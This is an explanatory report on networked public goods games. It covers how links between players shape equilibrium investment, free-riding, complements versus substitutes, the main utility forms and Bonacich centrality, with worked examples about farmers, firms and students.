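# Networked public goods games: how peer effects on a social network set equilibrium investment

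## What is a networked public goods game?

A networked public goods game is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each person decides how much money or effort to invest in something that also benefits the people they are linked to. Economists have used such games to study farming, industrial research, crime and schoolwork. The main question is how the pattern of links affects who invests and how much.

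During the Green Revolution, Indian farmers gained access to high-yielding seed varieties that they did not yet know how to manage. Using surveys that followed a nationally representative sample of rural households, Foster and Rosenzweig (1995) found in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* that a household earned more from the new seeds both as it gained experience with them and as its neighbours did. One farmer's trial therefore benefited nearby farmers who had not contributed to it. Their estimates also indicate that farmers deciding whether to adopt the seeds did not fully account for how much the rest of the village would gain from their learning.

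Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, interpret this as evidence of free-riding, or relying on other people's investment instead of one's own. They cite similar evidence from the oil industry, where firms drill fewer exploratory wells when they can learn from other firms' results.

Free-riding is the usual problem with public goods. A good is public when one person's use of it leaves just as much for others, and when nobody can shut others out. Street lighting and national defence are the textbook examples. People deciding whether to pay for such a good weigh their own cost against their own benefit and leave out the benefit to everyone else. They can also use whatever others provide without paying for it. Both considerations reduce investment, so voluntary provision tends to fall short of what would be best for the group. The same problem arises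 when people contribute effort instead of money. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats the reliability of a computer system as a public good because it depends on the effort of many people, each of whom may shirk.

In the traditional model the benefits of an investment reach everyone, while in the networked version they reach only people directly linked to the investor. For example, farmers learn from a seed trial only if they can see the field or talk to its owner. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, describe such goods as non-excludable along social or geographic links.

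In a networked game, people no longer share one total, so two farmers in the same village can have access to very different amounts of information. People who aren't linked still affect each other. Suppose Asha's fields border Ravi's, and Ravi's border Meera's, but Asha and Meera never meet. If Meera tests more seed, Ravi can test less, and then Asha has less to copy and must test more herself.

### The pieces of the game

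The game has n players, and player i chooses an investment x_i of zero or more. Papers also call this a contribution, effort, provision or action. The network matrix G describes the links between players, with one row and one column per player. The entry g_ij is 1 if player j's investment affects player i directly, and 0 otherwise. Some models allow other values, so one link can be stronger than another. Two players who share a link are neighbours. In most of the models, links run both ways, so g_ij = g_ji.

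Each player has a payoff, a number for how well off they end up, and it depends on their own investment and on their neighbours'. The next section takes up the formulas for payoffs. For working out behaviour, what matters is the best reply that a payoff leads to, meaning the investment that is best for a player given what everyone else invests. In the games that this report covers, the best reply is

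x_i = max(0, t_i − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j).

Player i's target, t_i, is the amount they would invest if nobody else did. At that point, one more unit would cost them exactly as much as it is worth to them. The sum is the total investment of i's neighbours. The interaction strength, δ, is how much a neighbour's investment changes player i's best investment. At δ = 0.5, two units from a neighbour replace one unit of their own. Many papers write δ with the opposite sign and call it β.

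Suppose a farmer's target is one hectare of the new seed, δ is 0.5, and three neighbours sow 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 hectares. The neighbours sow 1.2 hectares in total, and half of that is 0.6, so the farmer's best reply is to sow 0.4 hectares. If each neighbour sowed a full hectare instead, 1 − 1.5 would give −0.5, so the farmer would sow nothing. The "max" in the formula sets this floor at zero, which causes much of the difficulty of the theory.

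A Nash equilibrium is a set of investments, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own investment.

Nearly all of the work that follows assumes that the network is fixed, that the players know it, and that everyone chooses once and at the same time. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) set out these assumptions for the whole class of games in *Games Played on Networks*. All three are simplifications. A real farmer can wait a season and watch, and a one-shot game leaves out this further reason to delay. People also choose their links to some extent, but Kinateder and Merlino point out that most models of public goods provision ignore this.

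In *Network Games*, Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006) study the case where players know how many links they have but not who is at the other end. Someone deciding whether to get a vaccine, for example, may have a good idea of how many people they will meet over the year but not which people. Many of the equilibria that exist with full knowledge of the network disappear in this case, because players cannot fit their behaviour to details they do not know.

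### Two people and one link

In the smallest interesting case, two farmers, Asha and Ravi, share a link. Both have a target of 1, and δ is 0.5. Each farmer's best reply is to invest 1 minus half of the other's investment.

If both began at their target of 1, each would get the equivalent of 0.5 from the other and want to cut back to 0.5. With both at 0.5, each would get only 0.25 from the other and want to go up to 0.75. The next values are 0.625 and 0.6875, approaching 2/3. These rounds are only a way to find the equilibrium, since everyone chooses once in the game itself. We can also solve for it directly. If x is Asha's investment, putting Ravi's best reply into hers gives x = 1 − 0.5(1 − 0.5x), which simplifies to 0.75x = 0.5, so x = 2/3. Asha's 2/3 plus half of Ravi's 2/3 equals her target of 1.

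For any 0 ≤ δ < 1, the same steps show that each player invests 1/(1 + δ), which is about 0.91 for a weak link of δ = 0.1 and about 0.53 for δ = 0.9.

In the seed case, Asha gets the benefit of 1 unit of testing, just as she would working alone, but does only two thirds of a unit herself. Being neighbours lowers both farmers' costs, but neither learns more about the seed than they would alone. At the equilibrium, a little more testing by Asha would cost her as much as it benefits her, and would also give Ravi half that benefit at no cost to him. If both tested a little more, both would be better off, but neither does because each considers only their own gain.

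### Two meanings of "peer effect"

In this example, Ravi's testing makes Asha better off and also leads her to test less. Writers use "peer effect" for either effect, and confusing the two causes a lot of trouble.

The effect of a neighbour's investment on a player's welfare is an externality. Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016), in *Networks*, define externalities as situations where some people's behaviour affects the welfare of others, with second-hand smoke as a negative example and the gathering of information as a positive one. The effect on her choice depends on whether investments are strategic substitutes, where a neighbour's higher investment lowers her own best investment (δ above zero), or strategic complements, where it raises it (δ below zero). This second effect is closer to the peer effects that Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, describe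 as the dependence of individual outcomes on group behaviour.

Either kind of externality can go with either kind of response:

| | A neighbour's investment helps | A neighbour's investment harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Substitutes: one invests less in response** | A neighbour tests a new seed. The farmer learns from it and runs fewer tests. | A rival firm makes more of a similar product. The firm's own price falls and it cuts output. |
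| **Complements: one invests more in response** | A colleague masters a piece of software and can help others with it. Learning it becomes easier, so others learn more of it. | A teenager's friends smoke. The smoke is bad for the teenager, who also takes up smoking to fit in. |

If Asha's and Ravi's investments are complements, with δ = −0.5, each one's best reply is 1 plus half of the other's investment. In equilibrium each invests 2, twice what either would invest alone.

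The best reply describes only how neighbours affect a player's choice. Someone who watched only the choices of two linked players, and saw each cut back when the other did more, could not tell whether they were helping or hurting each other. Bramoullé and colleagues give three games that lead to the best reply above: a local public good, a game in which each player's action hurts the neighbours, and competition between firms with similar products. With a target of 1 and δ = 0.5, two linked players each choose 2/3 in all three games. In the public good game, that is less than would be best for the pair. In the standard version of the harmful game, it is too much, and both players would be better off at 1/2. Jackson and colleagues note that people tend to do too little of what helps others and too much of what harms them.

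### What an eigenvalue tells

Many of the results in this field depend on the eigenvalues of the network matrix G, which a two-person network can illustrate. Suppose each person has a number. Multiplying by G replaces each person's number with the sum of their neighbours' numbers. With two linked people, this swaps the numbers, so (3, 5) becomes (5, 3). For some patterns, the result is the original pattern multiplied by a single factor, and that factor is an eigenvalue. The pattern (1, 1) is unchanged, so 1 is an eigenvalue. The pattern (1, −1) becomes (−1, 1), which is the original times −1, so −1 is the other eigenvalue.

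These patterns are easiest to read as changes in investment. Suppose that, starting from the equilibrium of 2/3 each, Asha goes up by 0.1 and Ravi goes down by 0.1, which is the pattern that belongs to −1. Asha now gets less from Ravi, so she has a reason to stay above 2/3, and Ravi gets more from her, so he has a reason to stay below it. Their changes reinforce each other, but at δ = 0.5 the disturbance halves with each round of best replies. Asha's best reply is 0.05 above 2/3, then 0.025, and the disturbance dies out. At δ = 1 it would not shrink at all, and any split of the target between them would be an equilibrium. If both go up by 0.1, which is the pattern that belongs to 1, each has a reason to come back down.

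That is why the lowest eigenvalue, λmin(G), matters for substitutes. It measures how strongly a network can amplify back-and-forth free-riding. With complements, the highest eigenvalue matters instead, because neighbors' increases in investment reinforce each other.

The lowest eigenvalue depends on how the links are arranged, not only on how many there are. In a ring of four people, each linked to the two beside them, investments can alternate up and down so that everyone's neighbours move the opposite way, and the lowest eigenvalue is −2. In a triangle, each person also has two neighbours, but if one person's investment goes up and another's goes down, the third person's cannot move opposite to both, and the lowest eigenvalue is only −1. Bramoullé and colleagues found that, in general, a network amplifies free-riding most when it divides into two sides, with links between the sides but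 none within them.

### Where the model came from

Economists first worked out the case without a network, where everyone shares a single good. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium under very weak assumptions. They also showed that a small redistribution of wealth among the contributors leaves the total amount of the good unchanged, because those who gain wealth give more and those who lose it give less by the same amount. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, credit the paper with changing the research agenda on public goods for years. Among its surprising results, they list that lump-sum taxes on givers, spent on the good, completely crowd out private giving.

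The 1986 model has a single equilibrium because people in it want to give more when they are richer, which determines how much each person gives. With the best reply used here, a person's target does not depend on what they have left to spend, so at δ = 1 only the total is determined, and any split of it between Asha and Ravi is an equilibrium.

Two papers then added networks, with very different results. Ballester and colleagues studied a game in which efforts are complements between linked players, with some substitution among all players. When the interaction is weak enough, there is one equilibrium, in which everyone is active and each player's effort is proportional to their Bonacich centrality, a score that adds up all the walks through the network starting from that player and discounts the longer ones. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) studied substitutes, assuming that a neighbour's investment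 fully replaces one's own. They found that every network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and the others free-ride, and that many networks have only equilibria of this kind. No two contributors in these equilibria are linked, for reasons a later section explains. They also found that a new link can leave the group worse off, because it widens access to the good but weakens the incentive to provide it.

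In one paper, everyone invests an amount that depends on their position, and in the other, people invest either their full target or nothing. Bramoullé and colleagues showed in 2014 that the same best reply produces both patterns at different values of δ. For example, on a line of four people with targets of 1, everyone invests when δ is below about 0.618. Above that value, there are also equilibria in which one of the two middle people invests nothing, and at δ = 1 there are equilibria in which each person invests either the full target or nothing.

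## What utility function do the models use, and what does it assume?

A utility function is a formula that gives a player's payoff for every combination of investments. Many formulas lead to the best reply in the last section, and most of the literature uses one of two. In the benefit-minus-cost formula, neighbours add to a good that the player also invests in. In the linear-quadratic formula, neighbours change how much the player earns from each unit of their own investment. Players choose the same investments under both, but those investments affect the group differently.

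To keep the formulas short, let S_i stand for Σ_j g_ij x_j, the total investment of player i's neighbours.

### Benefit minus cost

Models of public goods usually start from

U_i = b_i(x_i + δS_i) − c_i x_i.

The amount in brackets is how much of the good player i can use, which is their own investment plus a share δ of what their neighbours invest. For a farmer, it is the information from her own seed tests plus the part of her neighbours' information that applies to her fields. The function b_i gives the benefit from this amount, and c_i is the cost per unit the player invests.

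Bramoullé and colleagues assume that b_i is increasing and concave, so each further unit adds benefit, but less than the unit before. They also assume that the first unit is worth more than it costs and that further units are eventually worth less than they cost. Without these two conditions, a player might never invest or might want to invest without limit.

A player who already has y units gains b_i′(y) from one more. Because this benefit falls as y grows, it equals the cost c_i at exactly one amount, the target t_i. The player's best reply is therefore to bring x_i + δS_i up to t_i. If the neighbours' supply δS_i is less than t_i, the player invests the difference, t_i − δS_i. If it is t_i or more, another unit would cost more than it is worth, and the player invests nothing.

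For example, suppose b(y) = 2 ln(1 + y) and c = 1. One more unit is worth 2/(1 + y), which equals the cost when y = 1, so the target is 1. If the cost rises to 1.25, the target falls to 0.6. Any other concave benefit with the same target would lead to the same choices.

As with Asha and Ravi, everyone who invests ends up with exactly their target amount, and each unit a neighbour invests saves them c_i δ.

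### The linear-quadratic form

The other standard formula is

U_i = t_i x_i − x_i²/2 − δx_i S_i.

The first term gives the player a return of t_i on every unit invested. The second reduces the return as investment grows, so that at investment x_i the next small unit earns x_i less than the first did. The third is the neighbours' effect, which lowers the return on every unit by δS_i when δ is positive. The next small unit is therefore worth t_i − x_i − δS_i, which is zero at x_i = t_i − δS_i. If δS_i is larger than t_i, even the first unit lowers utility, so the player invests nothing. This is the same best reply as before.

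Competition between firms fits this formula well. In Bramoullé and colleagues' model, firm i sells x_i units at a price of a − s(x_i + 2δS_i), where S_i is the total number of units sold by firms making similar products. Each unit costs d to make. The firm's profit equals 2s times the linear-quadratic utility, with a target of (a − d)/(2s).

The formula fits the seed farmers less well, because a farmer who runs no tests can still learn from a neighbour's field. In the formula, neighbours' investments appear only in the term that multiplies x_i, so a player who invests nothing gets a payoff of zero whatever the neighbours do.

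The formula is popular largely because it is convenient. Leng, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadratic Games on Networks*, point out that it allows investments of any size, covers both substitutes and complements, and can approximate more complicated payoffs. The equilibrium also has an explicit solution when everyone invests.

### The same choices, different welfare

Bramoullé and colleagues describe a wider class of utility functions that all have this best reply:

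U_i = V_i(x_i − t_i + δS_i) + W_i(x_−i).

The amount in the first brackets is how far the player's investment lies above or below t_i − δS_i. V_i rises until this gap reaches zero and then falls, so the player does best by closing the gap. W_i depends only on x_−i, everyone else's investments. Player i cannot control these, so W_i can be any function without affecting their choice.

Both standard formulas belong to this class. In the benefit-minus-cost formula, W_i is c_i δS_i, which grows as the neighbours invest more. In the linear-quadratic formula, V_i is minus half the square of the gap, and W_i is (t_i − δS_i)²/2. When δ is positive, this W_i shrinks as the neighbours invest more, until they invest so much that the player invests nothing.

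Suppose two linked people play a game with δ = 0.5 and a target of 1. One version uses the logarithmic benefit above with a cost of 1, and the other uses the linear-quadratic formula.

| | Benefit minus cost | Linear-quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player i's payoff** | 2 ln(1 + x_i + 0.5x_j) − x_i | x_i − x_i²/2 − 0.5x_i x_j |
| **Best reply** | 1 − 0.5x_j | 1 − 0.5x_j |
| **Equilibrium investment** | 2/3 each | 2/3 each |
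| **Payoff at equilibrium** | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| **Gain to i per small extra unit from j** | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| **Best equal investment for the pair** | 4/3 each | 1/2 each |
| **Payoff there** | 0.86 | 0.25 |

If both people invest x in the benefit-minus-cost game, each gets 2 ln(1 + 1.5x) − x. As x rises, the benefit grows at rate 3/(1 + 1.5x) and the cost at rate 1, so the best x is 4/3, twice the equilibrium investment. In the linear-quadratic game, each gets x − x², which is largest at x = 1/2. The pair's joint payoff in this game depends only on their total investment, so any split of a total of 1 maximizes it.

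A government that saw only these choices would therefore not know whether to subsidise or tax investment. It would also need evidence of how neighbours affect each other's welfare, such as prices, profits or crop yields.

*Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2020) makes this gap explicit. It studies how a planner with a limited budget should change people's incentives to invest, and it adds a separate term to the linear-quadratic utility function for "pure externalities", which are effects on a player's welfare that don't change the player's choice.

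### A public good with rising costs

Galeotti and colleagues also give a quadratic version of the local public good. One of their examples is a street where residents clear snow. Each resident starts with some service from the city, m_i, adds their own effort, and benefits from a share γ of the neighbours' efforts, where γ is between 0 and 1. The amount of the good that resident i enjoys is

y_i = m_i + x_i + γS_i,

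and the utility is

U_i = −(τ − y_i)²/2 − x_i²/2.

Here τ is the amount the resident would want if effort cost nothing. The first term is the loss from falling short of τ, and the second is the cost of effort, which rises faster the more the resident does.

One more unit of effort reduces the shortfall, which is worth τ − y_i, and costs x_i. Setting the two equal gives τ − m_i − x_i − γS_i = x_i, so

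x_i = (τ − m_i)/2 − (γ/2)S_i,

with a floor of zero where effort cannot be negative. The target is (τ − m_i)/2 and the interaction strength is δ = γ/2. Neighbours' efforts help the resident and lead them to do less, so investments are substitutes with a positive externality, as in the benefit-minus-cost formula.

The rising marginal cost of effort changes how much residents enjoy in equilibrium. Let τ = 2, m_i = 0 and γ = 0.8, so that the target is 1 and δ is 0.4. A resident alone does 1 unit and enjoys 1 unit. Two neighbours each do about 0.71 and enjoy about 1.29, because marginal cost falls as a resident does less, so each cuts back by only part of what the other provides. The pair would be best off if each did about 0.85. The best reply is linear only because both terms are quadratic. Other forms of rising marginal cost make it curved, which affects whether the equilibrium is unique.

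Galeotti and colleagues' welfare formulas show again that the best reply does not determine welfare. If everyone is active, the group's total utility at equilibrium is minus the sum of squared investments in the snow game, and plus half that sum in the linear-quadratic game without added externalities. A change in targets that raises the sum of squares therefore lowers total utility in the snow game and raises it in the linear-quadratic game.

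### When a neighbour's investment raises the return

The linear-quadratic utility also covers complements when δ is negative. The third term then becomes a gain, and each unit a neighbour invests raises the return on a player's own investment by |δ|. For example, a student may get more out of an hour of study when their friends study more, because the friends can help with hard problems. The friends' studying also raises the student's utility through this term, so the externality is positive.

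With two people, targets of 1 and δ = −0.25, each invests 1 + 0.25 × 4/3 = 4/3 at equilibrium and gets a payoff of 0.89. If each invested 2, they would reach their highest joint payoff, with 1 for each person. At δ = −0.5, the case in the last section, each invests 2 at equilibrium, but their joint payoff has no maximum because it keeps rising as both invest more. Models with strong complements therefore usually need an upper limit on investment, such as the 24 hours in a day that Bramoullé and colleagues mention.

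In the benefit-minus-cost formula, by contrast, a negative δ means that a neighbour's investment reduces what the player enjoys, so the player invests more to make up the loss, as when rival firms' advertising partly cancels out. Together, the two formulas cover all four combinations of helpful or harmful neighbours with substitutes or complements.

Some settings mix the two kinds of interaction. In a crime model that Bramoullé and colleagues analyse, everyone's crime reduces what is left to steal, while friends make crime less costly for one another. Player i's payoff is

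x_i(1 − αX) − cx_i(1 − φS_i),

where X is total crime, S_i is the crime of i's friends, and α, c and φ set the strength of crowding, cost and friendship, with φ no larger than α and c below 1. The best reply has a target of (1 − c)/(2α). Each unit of crime by a stranger lowers the player's own crime by 1/2, and each unit by a friend lowers it by (1 − cφ/α)/2. The friend's effect is weaker but never changes sign, so even friends' crimes are substitutes in this model.

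### Helping friends or fitting in

Most empirical studies of peer effects assume complements, and there the best reply hides another difference. People may do more when their friends do more because friends make the activity more rewarding, as in the linear-quadratic formula. They may also do it because they dislike being different. Economists usually write the second motive, conformity, as

U_i = a_i x_i − x_i²/2 − (d/2)(x_i − x̄_i)²,

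where x̄_i is the average investment of i's friends and d is how much i minds differing from it. Setting the value of one more unit, a_i − x_i − d(x_i − x̄_i), to zero gives

x_i = a_i/(1 + d) + (d/(1 + d)) x̄_i.

The best reply is again a straight line that rises with what friends do. Boucher, Rendall and colleagues (2024) stress in *Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects* that the two motives lead to the same best reply but very different policy advice.

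An example with two friends shows the difference. With a_i = 4/3 and d = 1/3, the conformist's best reply is 1 + 0.25x_j, the same as in the linear-quadratic example with δ = −0.25, so both pairs invest 4/3 each. The linear-quadratic pair make each other's effort more rewarding, and they would gain from a subsidy that moved them towards investing 2 each. The conformists are already at their best outcome, because they match each other and each invests what they would have chosen alone.

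The investment of people without friends can show which motive is at work. In the example, a person who only gets help from friends would invest 1 if they had none, while a conformist would invest 4/3. Boucher and colleagues use this difference to estimate the strength of each motive. Their method assumes that age, gender and so on affect effort in the same way for teenagers with and without friends, which they acknowledge can be a strong assumption.

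*Quantile Peer Effect Models* (2025) notes that the ambiguity is well known, and newer models often include both motives. *When the Norm is Wrong* (2026), which studies the take-up of microfinance loans, includes both in a model of yes-or-no decisions and warns that choosing the wrong peer effect can bias policy recommendations.

Conformity also means that a friend's extra effort can help or harm, depending on who is ahead. The earlier draft of the targeting paper, *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2019), gives the example of managers who run different divisions of an organisation and want to stay coordinated. A manager gains when a colleague who is behind catches up, and loses when a colleague who is far enough ahead moves further away.

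### Sum or average

The conformity formula uses the average of friends' investments, while the other formulas use the sum, which makes a difference when someone has more than one friend. Liu, Patacchini and Zenou (2013), in *Peer Effects*, compare the two using three identical people in a line. Suppose each person's best reply is 1 plus a quarter of the sum or average of their friends' investments. With the sum, the middle person invests about 1.71 and the two at the ends about 1.43, because the middle person has two friends and the others have one. With the average, all three invest 4/3. When the average counts, identical people who each have at least one friend invest the same amount in any network, so any differences in investment must come from differences between the people.

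Summing neighbours' investments fits cases where each neighbour's investment adds to the benefit. A farmer with three neighbours who test seed learns more than a farmer with one, and she loses nothing if a fourth neighbour moves in who tests nothing. If the model used the average instead, the newcomer would lower it and she would have to test more herself, which makes no sense for a public good. Averages fit cases where people compare themselves with a norm, as with smoking, dress or how hard it is acceptable to work at school.

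Liu and colleagues illustrate the norm with Doc, the leader of a street gang in 1930s Boston whom the sociologist William Foote Whyte studied. Doc was clever enough to do well at school but dropped out, and Whyte concluded that Doc did not want to leave his friends behind. If only the sum of his friends' schooling had mattered to Doc, having many friends would have given him a reason to continue.

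They also argue that the best policy depends on whether people respond to the sum or the average of their friends' actions. With the sum, helping one person also affects their friends, while with the average, a policy has to change the norm and so must reach most of the group. Their example is the businessman Eugene Lang's offer of a college scholarship to every pupil in a sixth-grade class in Harlem. Six years later, 40 of the 51 pupils who had stayed in the New York area seemed likely to go to college. The economist George Akerlof attributed this success to the offer reaching the whole class, though one class can't show whether the effects of scholarships for a few pupils would have spread just as well.

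This contrast is sharper than the formulas justify. If everyone has k friends, the average is the sum divided by k, so the two models differ only in interaction strength. One person's extra effort then spreads to friends in the averages model too. With a slope of 0.25, raising one person's target by 1 raises the group's total investment by 4/3, as much as spreading the same increase over everyone. The models differ in other ways only when some people have more friends than others.

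In survey data on American teenagers, Liu and colleagues found that the sum of friends' behaviour mattered for delinquency, while both the sum and the average mattered for schoolwork, the average more so. In the published version, *Endogenous peer effects* (Liu, Patacchini and Zenou, 2014), students again followed their friends' average in studying, and both the sum and the average mattered for sport.

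Averaging over friends also makes influence unequal. In the line of three, the middle person makes up all of each end person's average, but each end person makes up only half of the middle person's. The main results on networks assume that influence is the same in both directions. Bramoullé and colleagues show that their results on unique and stable equilibria still apply if one replaces g_ij with √δ_i √δ_j g_ij, where δ_i is player i's interaction strength, here proportional to one over i's number of friends.

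### What the linear-quadratic form assumes

Economists used the linear-quadratic utility function for years without knowing exactly what it assumes about people's preferences. Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, give a short list of conditions under which a player's preferences are strategically equivalent to a linear-quadratic utility. Two utility functions are strategically equivalent if they give the same ranking of the player's own options, whatever the other players do. The conditions can in principle be checked against people's choices.

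**Separability across opponents.** The player's utility is a sum with one term for each other player, and each term depends only on the player's own investment and that one person's. This rules out cases where the effect of one neighbour's investment depends on another's. Suppose a farmer has two neighbours. She wants to try a new seed if neither has tried it, or if both have, because she can then compare three fields. If only one has tried it, she prefers to wait and watch. The first neighbour's trial makes her less keen if the second has not tried the seed and more keen if the second has. No utility with separate terms can produce this pattern, and her choices in the four possible cases are enough to detect it.

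Many utilities in the literature are not separable, because the neighbours' total is inside a curved function. Root and Sadler show that most of them still have a separable utility that ranks the player's own options identically, which is all their result needs. Their proof requires at least three neighbours, each of whom could always tip the player's choice between any two options. Many network games fail that condition because investments cannot be negative, although one can often extend the range of investments to meet it. When each player has finitely many options, four choices may not be enough to detect a violation, and the sequence of comparisons needed can be arbitrarily long.

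**A constant rate of substitution.** One unit of investment by neighbour j always has the same effect on how a player ranks their own options as some fixed number of units by neighbour k. If one hectare of tests next door affects a farmer as much as two hectares further away, that ratio must hold however much the neighbours test. This rules out a student who responds only to the friend with the highest marks, because extra work by a weaker friend then has no effect until the weaker friend takes the lead. Boucher and colleagues use a more general norm that allows for this and estimate which friends matter.

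With separability and a constant rate of substitution, a player's preferences are strategically equivalent to a utility of the form

U_i = B(x_i) + C(x_i) Σ_j g_ij x_j,

where B and C can be any functions of the player's own investment. Root and Sadler suggest this as a natural way to go beyond the linear-quadratic formula.

The model assumes linear best replies, meaning that each extra unit the neighbours invest changes a player's best investment by the same amount. This rules out peer effects that weaken as the neighbours invest more. In one of Root and Sadler's examples, the best investment rises with the logarithm of the neighbours' total, so going from 1 to 2 units has the same effect as going from 10 to 20.

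Suppose a player's best investment is 0 against one set of neighbours' investments and 2 against another. **Midpoint indifference** requires the player to be indifferent between 0 and 2 when each neighbour invests halfway between their two amounts. With linear best replies, the player's best investment at that halfway point is 1, so the condition means that investing one unit too much is exactly as bad as investing one unit too little.

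A player whose best reply is linear can still lose more from investing too much than from investing too little by the same amount. In Root and Sadler's counterexample, utility is (b_i − x_i)e^{x_i} + e^{x_i}S_i, where S_i is the neighbours' total investment, and the best reply is x_i = b_i − 1 + S_i. If b_i = 1 and S_i = 1, the best investment is 1, which gives a payoff of e, about 2.72. Investing 0 gives 2, a loss of about 0.72, while investing 2 gives 0, a loss of about 2.72. A linear-quadratic player with the same best reply would lose equally from both.

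The benefit-minus-cost formula usually fails this condition as well. With the logarithmic benefit, a target of 1 and no help from neighbours, investing 0.5 gives a payoff of 0.31 and investing 1.5 gives 0.33, so the player would rather overshoot. The two standard formulas are therefore not strategically equivalent, although they have the same equilibria when people can invest any amount. The difference matters when people can choose only certain amounts. Bramoullé and Kranton, whose framework also covers yes-or-no choices, require V_i to be symmetric around zero, so that players choose the available option closest to their ideal investment.

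Strategic equivalence covers only how a player ranks their own options, and Root and Sadler warn against using it to judge welfare. In their example, one utility is

b_i x_i − x_i² + x_i ln S_i

and the other is

−e^{x_i} − e^{b_i − x_i} S_i.

Under either utility function, a player prefers a higher investment x′ to a lower one x exactly when S_i is greater than e^{x + x′ − b_i}. The player would therefore make the same choice between any two investments under both functions, whatever the neighbours do. But when the neighbours invest more, the player is better off under the first function and worse off under the second.

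## How much does each person invest at equilibrium?

The utility function affects choices only through the best reply, so equilibrium investments depend only on the targets, the interaction strength and the network. They are easiest to calculate when everyone invests a positive amount, because the floor at zero then has no effect.

### When everyone is active

If everyone invests a positive amount, each person's investment satisfies

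x_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j = t_i.

There is one such equation per person, so n people give n equations with n unknowns. In matrix form they are (I + δG)x = t. Here x and t list everyone's investments and targets, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The solution is

x = (I + δG)⁻¹ t,

where the raised −1 means the inverse, the matrix that undoes multiplication by I + δG. Each row of the inverse holds one person's weights on everybody's targets.

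For Asha and Ravi at δ = 0.5, each farmer's investment puts a weight of 4/3 on their own target and −2/3 on the other's. With both targets at 1, each invests 2/3, as before. If Asha's target rises to 1.5 and Ravi's stays at 1, Asha invests 4/3 and Ravi 1/3. Her target is 50% higher than his, but she invests four times as much, because her higher target leads him to cut back and his cut leads her to invest still more.

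### Adding up walks

The inverse is hard to interpret directly, but as long as the interaction is not too strong it equals an endless sum:

x = t − δGt + δ²G²t − δ³G³t + …

Golub (2025) explains the complements version of this sum in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* as reactions that spread through the network, with each term adding one more round. For Asha and Ravi, the sum is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.125 + …. Its running totals, 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, match the values in their rounds of best replies.

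The powers of G count walks, which are routes along the links that may pass through the same person more than once. The entry of G² for persons i and j is the number of two-step walks from i to j, the entry of G³ is the number of three-step walks, and so on. If everyone has the same target t, person i invests

x_i = t(1 − δw₁ + δ²w₂ − δ³w₃ + …),

where w₁ is the number of one-step walks that start at i (the number of neighbours), w₂ the number of two-step walks, and so on.

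With substitutes, δ is positive and the signs of the terms alternate. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) explains why. A person invests less when a neighbour invests more, so one-step walks reduce investment. Two-step walks raise it, as when more seed tests by Meera led Ravi to test less and Asha to test more. With complements, δ is negative, so every term is positive and each walk raises investment.

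Take three people in a line, with targets of 1 and δ = −0.3. The middle person has more walks of odd length than the people at the ends:

| Steps in the walk | Weight per walk | Walks from the middle | Walks from an end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 4 | 4 |
| **Weighted sum up to 4 steps** | | 1.92 | 1.57 |
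| **Weighted sum of all walks** | | 1.95 | 1.59 |

The middle person invests about 1.95 and each end person about 1.59. These investments are best replies to each other, since 1 + 0.3 × (1.59 + 1.59) is about 1.95 and 1 + 0.3 × 1.95 is about 1.59.

### Bonacich centrality

The weighted sum of walks is a person's Bonacich centrality. Phillip Bonacich proposed the measure in 1987, building on earlier work by Leo Katz, as an index of a person's influence or power in a social network. Sociologists have many such measures and choose between them mostly by intuition. Ballester and colleagues gave this one a basis in behaviour by showing that it determines each person's equilibrium choice in a game played on the network.

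Their game also has some substitution among all players. Suppose that in the line of three, each unit of the group's total investment X lowers the return on everyone's investment by 0.1. At equilibrium, each person's investment is x_i = 1 − 0.1X + 0.3S_i, where S_i is again the neighbours' total. Because X is the same for everyone, the new term has the same effect as cutting a shared target from 1 to about 0.66. Everyone invests less than before, with the middle person now investing 1.29 and the ends 1.05. The middle person's share of the total is still 38%, which is their share of the group's total centrality.

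Papers define the score in two ways, which can make their results seem to conflict. Ballester and colleagues include the walk of zero steps, so someone without links scores 1, and investment equals the target times the score. Bonacich's original version, which Bramoullé and Kranton use, starts with the one-step walks to a person's neighbours. When all targets are 1, this version equals the neighbours' total investment. By this measure, more central people invest more under complements and less under substitutes.

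With complements, the sum grows forever unless |δ| times the network's highest eigenvalue is below 1. That eigenvalue is √2 for the three-person line, so the limit on |δ| is about 0.707. At δ = −0.7, just below the limit in size, the middle person invests 120 and the ends invest 85 each. Golub shows that, close to the limit, the pattern of investment depends almost entirely on the network rather than on individual targets. In this line, the ratio of middle to end investment approaches √2. Past the limit, no finite set of investments is an equilibrium. The matrix formula still produces numbers at δ = −0.8, but they are negative, about −9.3 for the middle person.

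### Why well-connected people invest less under substitutes

With δ = +0.3 (substitutes) instead of −0.3 (complements), the middle person in the line of three invests 0.49 and each end person 0.85. The order has reversed because each extra neighbour now supplies some of what a person would otherwise have to provide, instead of making that person's own investment more worthwhile.

The number of neighbours isn't the only thing that matters, as a line of five people shows. Bramoullé and Kranton use this case to compare the two kinds of interaction, again with targets of 1:

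| | End | Second | Middle | Fourth | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Complements, δ = −0.3** | 1.66 | 2.19 | 2.32 | 2.19 | 1.66 |
| **Substitutes, δ = 0.3** | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The second person and the middle person both have two neighbours. When investments are substitutes, the second person invests less than the middle person, because one of the second person's neighbours is an end person, who gets little help and so invests a lot. The middle person's neighbours both invest little, so the middle person has to invest more.

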